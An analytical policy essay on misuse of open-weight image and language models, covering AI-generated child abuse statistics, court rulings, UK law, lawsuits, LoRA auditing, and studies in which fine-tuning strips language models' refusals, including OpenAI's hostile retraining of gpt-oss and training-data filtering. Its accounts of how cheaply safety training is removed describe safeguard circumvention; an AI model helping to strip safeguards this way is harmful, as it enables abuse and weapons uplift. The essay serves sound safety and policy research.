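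Within weeks, users were sexualising photographs of real people with Grok's image-editing feature. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, according to an NBC News report cited by Kamachee and colleagues. A closed service with weak controls can make abuse easier than open weights do, because anyone with an account can use it without downloading a model, finding a LoRA or owning a graphics card.

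xAI could restrict the feature for all of them at once, an option that Alibaba does not have for copies of Wan. Whether a company uses that power depends on its own choices and on pressure from outside. After the backlash, NBC News reported, Musk's social network X limited some of the sexual deepfakes, but Grok would still make them.

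## Recorded abuse, the law and the limits on testing

Counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are rising fast, but they don't show how much comes from closed services like Grok and how much from retrained open models. The most widely quoted count does not measure how many such images exist.

### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British non-profit that helped Black Forest Labs remove known CSAM from its data, finds abuse images online and assesses them against the law. IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports totals of 6,310 and 4,512, and says girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which IWF had recorded age and gender. The 40 percent increase compares six months with twelve, and IWF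 found 2.8 times as many images per month as in 2025.

The count includes only still images that meet the legal definition, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. It is a minimum, because the IWF counts only the images it finds. It could also rise without anyone making more images, if analysts search harder or offenders share more openly.

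Kamachee and colleagues quote IWF's figure of a 26,362 percent rise in photorealistic AI abuse videos between 2024 and 2025, which means there were about 265 times as many. The percentage is so large partly because there were few videos in 2024.

According to InternetUA's summary, children also made 420 reports to a removal service in the first half of 2026 about explicit images of themselves that they believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

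The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts the reports that companies and the public send to its CyberTipline, rather than individual images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports involving generative AI for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. The 2023 reports were a tiny part of that year's total, which was roughly 36.2 million according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG).

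NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 shows how little of the total concerns people making images:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| AI involved in an unknown way | 133,000 |
| Users trying to make CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
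| Suspected CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chat | 3,000 |

Only about one report in 200 falls into the category that most people would imagine from the headline number. (The figures are rounded down, so they add up to less than 1.5 million.)

The Amazon reports misled many people for months. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which a company may tick for a picture that a model made, a user's prompt, or an old photograph in a training dataset. In July 2025 The New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of that year under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and later told Bloomberg that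 none concerned AI-generated material. It had been checking training data against databases of known abuse images.

Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse images. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) said the company deliberately set its scans to flag too much, producing "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon also said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack the information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. In late January 2026 NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

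Amazon's scans may also have inflated the earlier rise, from 4,700 to 67,000, which Kamachee and colleagues cite as part of a surge in abuse after Stable Diffusion's release. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it ticked the box on all of them, they made up 46 percent of that year's total. NCMEC also changed its form in October 2023 so that companies could label individual files as AI-generated, which may have led them to mention AI more often. Even without Amazon's reports, the total would have risen nearly eightfold.

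Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. She was right that the reports did not show one, but NCMEC's later breakdown shows about 400,000 reports for 2025, excluding Amazon's, which is six times the total for 2024. NCMEC's staff also classified more than 158,000 images and videos from the 2023 to 2025 reports as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000 that way. The staff's count is a better guide to the amount of material than the number of reports, but it covers only files that somebody reported.

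Neither organisation's figures show what share of the abuse comes from open or retrained models, because a picture usually arrives without any record of the program that made it. The CyberTipline also depends heavily on companies monitoring their own services, so a closed service that monitors its users generates many reports, while a model on a home computer generates none until its user shares a picture. OpenAI sent 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. That number reflects OpenAI's monitoring as well as its users' behaviour, and there is no equivalent figure for Stable Diffusion.

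### Possessing artificial images at home

In October 2023 Meta told NCMEC that someone on Instagram had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images, and had explained that they came from Stable Diffusion. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The appeal court's opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), sets out the government's allegations that he installed the model on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and made hundreds of images of young children. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16.

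On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that the government could not prosecute him for possessing the images at home. The other three charges remain.

The ruling depends on several Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban possession of sexual images of real children, even at home, because demand for them leads to abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appear to show a minor, because making them involves no child abuse. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor is real.

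Anderegg's images are obscene, but the government concedes that they do not depict any actual child. The judges therefore had to decide whether the images were more like the films in *Stanley* or the photographs in *Osborne*. The government argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for images of real abuse, and that realistic fakes make it hard to prove that a real child was abused. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002, writing in response to the last that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

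The Seventh Circuit reluctantly followed this argument, the most general form of the free-expression objection. The Supreme Court had left room for evidence of a much more direct link between artificial images and abuse, but the judges found that the government had only repeated its old arguments. Their own review of the research was inconclusive. Two of the three judges added an opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance because the technology had changed so much.

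The concern about proof has held up better than the others. In 2002 the Court could treat fakes indistinguishable from real images as a prediction, but police and NCMEC now have to sort real victims from invented ones. Punishing private possession is still hard to justify on this ground alone, because one person's freedom would depend on how well investigators can analyse another person's files.

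The ruling may protect fewer people than it seems to. People who keep photographs often did not take them, but those who keep images from a generator on a home computer frequently made them too, so prosecutors can charge production instead of possession. The court did not decide whether the right to possess obscene material at home extends to making it there. The ruling also does not cover altered photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court described in 2002 as closer to real abuse images, so it is unlikely to protect someone who personalizes a model on a real child.

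Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, objects that the images were never wholly artificial. Stable Diffusion's training data included pictures of real abuse, so real children were "used" to make whatever the model generates. The harm to those children is a good reason to regulate training data, but a weaker basis for convicting a user. Abuse images were a minute fraction of the data, and the model could probably have produced the same pictures by combining lawful ones. A prosecutor would struggle to show that any particular picture depended on the abuse images.

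### The British offence of adapting a model

In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts sections 46A to 46C into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. Section 46A makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a LoRA, a retrained model or a website that runs one.

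Prosecutors do not have to find a picture made with the tool. This could matter a great deal for LoRAs, whose makers may never see the pictures other people generate with them.

The offence did not take effect as soon as many reports suggest. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect that June, according to the law firm DWF's guide for police, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 72, which creates the offence, starts on a date the government sets by regulation, and the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as not in force on 25 August. In October, InternetUA's summary described adapting a model for this purpose as already illegal. Making or possessing the images themselves was a crime in Britain well before the Act.

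Northern Ireland and Scotland get parallel offences, which their own authorities bring into force under the commencement rules in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Scottish offence covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while those in Northern Ireland and in England and Wales also cover some drawings and cartoons.

A general-purpose model such as FLUX does not appear to fall under section 46A, because its developers did not make or adapt it for creating abuse images. This partly answers the open-research objection, since a law against any model *capable* of producing CSAM would threaten most image generators that can depict people. IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, comes close to asking for such a law when she says technology companies must build tools that nobody could use for this abuse, a standard no open image model can meet if users can retrain it.

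Because the law against tools also focuses on their purpose, it may not help to stop a user who combines a lawful model of adult nudity with a lawful model that draws children. Neither uploader has made a tool for abuse, though the user still commits a crime by making the picture.

People accused of possessing or supplying a tool have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. This defence does not cover making or adapting one. Hosting companies are not guilty of storing a user's file if they did not know what it was and remove it promptly once they find out. Without that protection, a site with millions of models would risk prosecution for each one. But the protection gives sites little incentive to check what they host, and archivists have already uploaded large numbers of files to Hugging Face without descriptions.

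The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes another offence as covering people who provide, maintain or moderate websites used to share abuse images. The statute is narrower, because section 77 requires an intention to facilitate child sexual exploitation or abuse. Running a site carelessly would not be enough. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. For sexual images of adults, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence concerning intimate image generators, the kind of tool behind "nudify" apps.

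### Lawsuits against developers

In the United States, people who say they are victims have brought a class action against Stability AI and SpaceXAI, the new name of Elon Musk's xAI. New plaintiffs joined in July 2026, alleging that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children, according to Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

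When the alleged misuse took place, SpaceXAI could block requests to Grok, but Stability AI had no control over downloaded copies of its models. A case against Stability AI therefore has to rest mostly on what it did before release, such as how it chose its training data and whether it tested the model for abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues make an argument that would help the plaintiffs. They write that developers who train a realistic video model without effective filtering, add too few safeguards and then publish the weights "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. US courts often consider whether harm was foreseeable when they decide negligence cases. After several years of Stable Diffusion, a developer could hardly say that nobody expected this kind of misuse. But a plaintiff also has to connect a particular image to a particular developer's model, and the missing record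 that makes the statistics hard to interpret makes this difficult too. SpaceXAI may have logs, but for a model on someone's laptop, the evidence may depend on the police seizing the machine or the user talking about it, as the sender did in Anderegg's case.

A separate lawsuit from August 2026 concerns training data. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says that a man abused her when she was a small child and distributed recordings of it. She alleges that this material entered Grok's training data and that Grok now generates new abuse images of her. According to Jankowicz, her lawyers say that Canada's child-protection centre has identified some of these images, and that Grok's terms allow xAI to train on public posts and on Grok's own output. If they can prove this, the case would avoid the difficulty with Jankowicz's argument about Anderegg, because the images depict a real, identifiable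 person.

The objection to suing developers is that they might stop publishing weights, and hospitals, artists and safety researchers would lose access too. This risk is serious if developers are liable for anything users do with a retrained model. It is much smaller if liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable steps, which is closer to Kamachee and colleagues' position. A developer could then defend itself by showing how it had filtered and tested its model. That would also give companies a reason to publish more about filtering than the single sentence in Wan's technical report. Small developers would still find it harder than large ones to pay for testing and lawyers.

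### When the test is a crime

Developers usually test what a model can produce by prompting it and looking at the results, but a successful test for CSAM produces an illegal image. For this reason, Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses as a substitute, and could not check how well these represented the real danger. The Anderegg ruling does not help American testers, because the charge of producing the images stands.

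In November 2025, the British government proposed a "technology testing defence" for people who test AI models for CSAM, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in the House of Lords, introduced it in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025). In the debate later that month, one speaker said that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" because creating an illegal image during a test could lead to prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The amendment gave ministers the power to create the defence for authorised testers by regulation, so testers have no protection until ministers use that power.

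Limiting the defence to authorised testers is sensible because offenders could otherwise claim to be doing research, but it restricts independent researchers. Much of what we know about the weaknesses of image models comes from university groups that didn't need permission. If only developers and a few approved organisations may run the most important test, outsiders will have to trust their results. Ministers could reduce this problem by authorising some university researchers and requiring testers to publish failure rates.

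Testing an open model as released does not show what it can do after fine-tuning, which was the main gap in the tests that Black Forest Labs commissioned. But a tester who fine-tunes a model to see whether it can produce abuse images has adapted a tool for creating them, which section 46A bans. The Act's defence for preventing or investigating crime might apply. A testing scheme for open models should also cover fine-tuning explicitly, or cautious organisations will test only the released versions.

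### Auditing a LoRA without making a picture

In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn announced Gaussian probing, a test that produces no images (WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). Vinith Suriyakumar, the lead researcher, had previously shown that harmless fine-tuning can bring back concepts erased from a model.

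The method examines LoRAs, each of which adds a correction BA to a matrix of the original model and so changes that matrix's response to a signal x by BAx. The researchers feed in random numbers instead of a prompt and record how the LoRA changes the signals at several points inside the model, without ever producing a finished picture. They average these changes into a summary of what the LoRA does. LoRAs trained for similar purposes tend to change the signals in similar ways, so the researchers can compare a new file's summary with those of files already known to be abusive, otherwise harmful or safe.

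The researchers tested variations of three types of model and identified those adapted for CSAM with 100 percent accuracy. This is a promising result, but a perfect score does not mean that the method never misses. If it catches all n abusive LoRAs in a test, the highest miss rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives a p of roughly 3/n. With 100 abusive LoRAs in the test (an invented number), the method could still miss up to 3 percent of such files.

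False alarms matter even more on a busy site. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's figure of 446,000 LoRAs trained on the site in 2024, or about 37,000 a month. If the method wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless files (also an invented figure), Civitai would have about 370 false alarms a month, compared with the 5 to 10 models optimised for CSAM that it had reported removing each month. Staff would have to sort the real cases from the false alarms without generating a picture, perhaps from the description, the training images or the uploader's other files.

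Gaussian probing can show that someone has specialised a model for abuse, but developers also need to know whether an ordinary model can combine children and sexual content by itself, or whether two lawful LoRAs would do so together, and the method cannot show either. It is better suited to hosting sites, which could check files at upload even when they have misleading names or no description. The method takes little compute, and the researchers say that evading it would require careful changes to the LoRA.

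If a British host used the method, a flag on a file might count as knowledge of what the file was, and the host would then have to remove the file promptly to keep its legal protection. A cautious company could decide it is safer not to scan. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring large hosts to scan, or by giving them a short period to investigate a flag before they become liable.

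## Open language models whose refusals were trained away

Open language models have much the same history as open image generators. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Developers of language models worry about different harms, though, mainly that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

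### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. At this stage it can continue almost any document, whether a recipe or a threatening letter, and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, a step they call alignment.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two most common methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the kinds people prefer more likely.

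Instruction tuning minimises

L = −Σ log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ)

where u_i is a user's request, s_i the standing instructions that come with it, a_i the response the developer wants, θ the model's weights, and p the probability that the model gives that response. Suppose someone asks for help with a burglary, and the untrained model gives a polite refusal a probability of 0.2 (an invented number). The example then adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the total. If training raises the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

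The formula works for any response a developer chooses, so the same process can train a model to refuse or to stop refusing. It does not remove the model's information about locks.

Refusal training, like concept erasure in image models, changes a finished model's weights so that it responds differently to certain prompts. Erased Stable Diffusion was meant to remove the ability to draw a concept, while refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes only whether the model uses it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, who described fine-tuning as typically adding a "wrapper" around unchanged abilities.

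The language-model counterpart of Stable Diffusion's output filter is a separate moderation model that blocks prompts or answers that break the rules. Users who run the language model at home can leave out the moderation model, just as they can disable Stable Diffusion's filter. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), companies that build on its open models may have to add safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's hosted products.

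The retrained models on Civitai correspond to the "uncensored" language models that people share online. Many people have lawful reasons to want one. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

### Refusals that disappear after fine-tuning

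Qi and colleagues tested how well refusals survive fine-tuning in Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They wrote 330 harmful requests based on the uses Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. Fine-tuning on no more than 100 harmful examples removed most of the effect of that training in both models. The retrained models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that the examples didn't cover. This makes sense if the models already contained the knowledge and fine-tuning only had to remove the refusals.

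Fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless instructions also weakened the refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of the effects of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse. They imagine a developer who fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high-school students and, trusting the original safety training, never checks whether it still works. The illustrator who unknowingly restores an image model's ability to generate nudity after it was erased has the same problem.

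*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up this research by saying that closed models are vulnerable too, but that removing safety training is "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights are public. The evidence for "far cheaper" is thin. Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's service for less than 20 cents, while another group spent up to $200 on computing to do the same to the largest Llama 2 model. The models and methods differ too much to compare the prices fairly, but cost was evidently not a major obstacle in either case. The lasting difference is that OpenAI could still screen its customers' training data or close the service.

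Researchers have since proposed many ways to make safeguards last longer. Casper and colleagues write that leading methods of safety training and unlearning still give way within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Developers of special tamper-resistant methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in tests by other researchers even the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, because a single training step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, for instance, 10,000 examples is only 625 steps. Methods that last longer also tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable. (Models that never learned the dangerous material hold out much longer, as the next section explains.)

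These numbers are close to the 100 steps that restored Van Gogh's style to an image model from which it had been erased. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much this slows anyone down.

### Did the lesson come from image models?

When Qi and colleagues published their results in October 2023, people had been removing Stable Diffusion's filter and retraining the model for more than a year, but the paper's review of earlier research discusses only language models. Qi and colleagues may have known about the image cases, but the omission suggests that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the problem independently.

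Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens language models' refusals. About a year later, Suriyakumar and colleagues showed that it also revives erased concepts in image models. GIFT's developers borrowed part of their method from a defence for language models.

Individual researchers have carried ideas between the two fields. Rohit Gandikota, who led the work on Erased Stable Diffusion, later co-wrote a study of tampering with language models. Stephen Casper worked on *Deep Ignorance* and on the study of video models with Kamachee and colleagues, who treat Stable Diffusion's history as a precedent for video. In their paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues directly compare image generators with language models, citing the use of modified image generators to make CSAM as a precedent for people fine-tuning and sharing open models for harmful purposes.

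In earlier policy research, Kapoor and colleagues gave the language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL as their two examples of an open model and assessed the risks of both with the same method.

### Marginal risk

That method measures marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies. For example, an open language model that describes dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

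Kapoor and colleagues' assessment has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who might carry it out, how much of the harm happens without open models, and what already protects people against it. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make the harm worse, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not covered all the steps. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

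Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk for NCII to be considerable. People had long made fake nudes with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, but open models let people train and share versions that depict a particular person. The researchers thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop, but that cracking down on versions made for NCII was feasible and justified.

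The other case was using AI to search software for security flaws. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, attackers already had automated tools, and defenders could use the same models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks and AI agents that find previously unknown flaws. The method is still useful, but the 2024 assessment needs to be redone.

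An assessment of marginal risk also depends on which model the analyst compares the new one with. Anyone could already download Stable Diffusion 1 when Stability AI released version 2, so an unfiltered version 2 would have added little marginal risk. An analyst can use the same reasoning to justify each later release by comparing it with the one before. As an invented example, if each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 percent, each increase looks acceptable, but together they raise it by about 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

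### What the official reports made of it

President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, which published it in July 2024. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for now.

Some of NTIA's strongest evidence of harm came from image generators. In the *Societal Risks and Well-Being* part of its report, the agency used Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk and found that open models increase that risk for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. It named Stable Diffusion 1.5 and noted that people had built apps on retrained versions of it. It also wrote that open models generate most such material, but gave no figure. The agency was less sure about political deepfakes, and thought open models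 might not make the problem much worse because closed models could already produce them.

The report was supposed to cover powerful models with at least 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and NTIA noted that no open image generator at the time was large enough to qualify. The agency therefore treated the image cases as a guide to what larger models might do. This helps explain why it recommended no restrictions despite finding a clear increase in harm, since a rule for large new models would not have affected the small ones that people were already using to make abusive images.

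A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A small image model can make a convincing fake nude, whereas help with a biological weapon probably requires a large and capable language model. A size threshold designed to address biological weapons therefore won't cover small image models that can make fake nudes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a risk with no obvious parallel in the image cases. Bengio and colleagues also note that when a hosting site removes a model, casual misuse becomes significantly harder.

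The section does not mention Stable Diffusion, although the report elsewhere lists non-consensual intimate imagery as a well-documented harm. That is a missed opportunity, because the section describes a major gap in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, and image models have by far the longest record of people trying to get around safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open models without evaluating the risks, and should do extra testing because people can fine-tune the models and remove the safeguards. This comes close to a policy recommendation, although they say they make no specific ones.

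### OpenAI retrains its own model to be dangerous

OpenAI had run such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can modify.

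They therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for harm and kept the results private. They first trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

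OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained models would reach the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also wanted to know whether they would be more dangerous than models people could already get (their marginal risk).

Refusal rates alone do not show what a model can do after retraining. On detailed questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it did better than the human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task OpenAI treats as an important obstacle for a novice.

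On one of OpenAI's tests, the retrained biology model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High". It scored lower than o3 on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the two were about equal and that gpt-oss was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's open R1 model. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the work was under way. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss.

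Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because they managed their time and tools badly. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss was below "High" in both areas, and the company released it.

### How far the test can be trusted

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It turned down three of the 12 that the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

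One rejected recommendation was to let the model make several attempts in every test and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from doing more. Another was to stop using one laboratory troubleshooting test to decide whether a model is "High", because the test covers the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying its removal would leave a major gap. Because gpt-oss did worse than experts on this test, keeping it also made a "High" rating less likely. But the model also fell short on a newer troubleshooting test, so dropping the old one might not have changed the outcome.

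Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything the model could do. Their training data was fairly small, and an attacker might use better tools. These limits make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss. DeepSeek's model and the others might also have scored higher after retraining, which would make gpt-oss less of an advance. The finding that gpt-oss added little to what was available is therefore better supported than the finding that it was below "High".

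The test covered only biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also checked how gpt-oss responds to requests for sexual content involving minors, the main harm in the image cases, but reported results only for the models as released. The larger model gave acceptable answers 96.7 percent of the time on OpenAI's harder set of conversations, and the smaller model 86.6 percent. Retraining that removes refusals in general would presumably lower both figures.

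Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals almost completely, so the result is also not evidence that the model resists tampering. Bengio and colleagues cite gpt-oss as an example of a developer adopting techniques to make a model harder to misuse, and report that the hostile versions stayed below the "High" threshold. Those versions stayed below it because they were not capable enough, so the result offers no reassurance about stronger models. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues, and that developers will then need new ways to release them safely.

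They also write that there was "little prior work" on open-weight releases to learn from, and they cite no research on image generators. OpenAI had done some itself in 2021, when it tested what GLIDE would add to existing public tools. Alex Nichol, the first author of the GLIDE paper, is listed as a contributor to gpt-oss. The hostile fine-tuning was the main new element in 2025.

### Has anyone else done it?

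Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. None of the developers of the ten video model families reported such a test either. Casper and colleagues looked mainly at models from 2025, so the developer of an open language model released in 2026 may have followed OpenAI's example. The advice to do so has spread, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open model.

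A company smaller than OpenAI would struggle to copy the full test, because it assumes an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and relies on OpenAI's own training methods. A cheaper version that only removes the refusals and repeats the usual safety tests would still be worth doing, because most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web.

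Developers also lack a standard way to run these tests. Casper and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the training data and settings, and that a safeguard may withstand one kind of tampering but fail against another. A developer could therefore choose a weak attack, report that its model withstood it, and appear to have done what OpenAI did.

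## Language models trained without dangerous knowledge

Refusal training leaves a language model's knowledge in place, and a short round of fine-tuning can bring it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge by removing texts related to biological threats from the training data. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But four months later, Creţu and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning removed almost all of the difficulty added by filtering out pictures of children.

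### A word list, then a classifier

The training data held about 500 million documents, too many for a large language model to read at a reasonable cost. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran a quick test on every document and a more careful one on the few that failed it.

The test that needed less computing power checked each document for 6,178 technical terms. To compile the list, the researchers had a large language model pick terms from about 15,000 scientific papers related to biological threats, then removed terms that were also common in general biology papers. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two listed terms and went straight into the training data.

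The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text contains threat-related knowledge. It rejected any document with a passage that scored above 0.0105, or about 1 percent. In an example with invented numbers, a bread recipe contains no listed terms and stays in the data. A news story about a flu vaccine contains three, so it goes to the classifier, scores 0.004 and also stays. A technical review of research on dangerous viruses scores 0.7 and is removed.

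In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98 percent of the threat-related ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. One listed term, "bioinformatics", appears in many ordinary scientific documents. The classifier was meant to let such documents back in.

Building and running both stages took 0.83 percent as many arithmetic operations as training one model, but the share of machine time was larger. Filtering used 80 data-centre processors for about a day and a half, while a training run used 128 for about five days, so filtering took almost a fifth as much processor time. Better engineering could probably reduce this, and a developer can reuse the filtered data for several models.

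### What the filtered models lacked

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from general web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and more questions and answers. For the models trained on filtered data, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

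Testing for real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that experts consider related to biological threats but harmless in itself. One weakness of the set is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers removed the questions that three other language models could answer correctly from the options alone, which were almost a third of the set. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options together. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most likely one as the model's choice.

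| | Unfiltered | Word list only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Threat-related questions, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would get 25 percent of the questions right. When the program scored each option separately, the filtered models did no better than that, but when they could see the options, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the filtered models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

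The general tests covered broad knowledge, common sense and reading. The two-stage model's higher average comes mainly from one reading test, so differences of about a point between separately trained models probably mean little. The word list alone lowered the broad knowledge score from 44.9 to 43.2 percent. That test includes some biology, where a loss is unsurprising.

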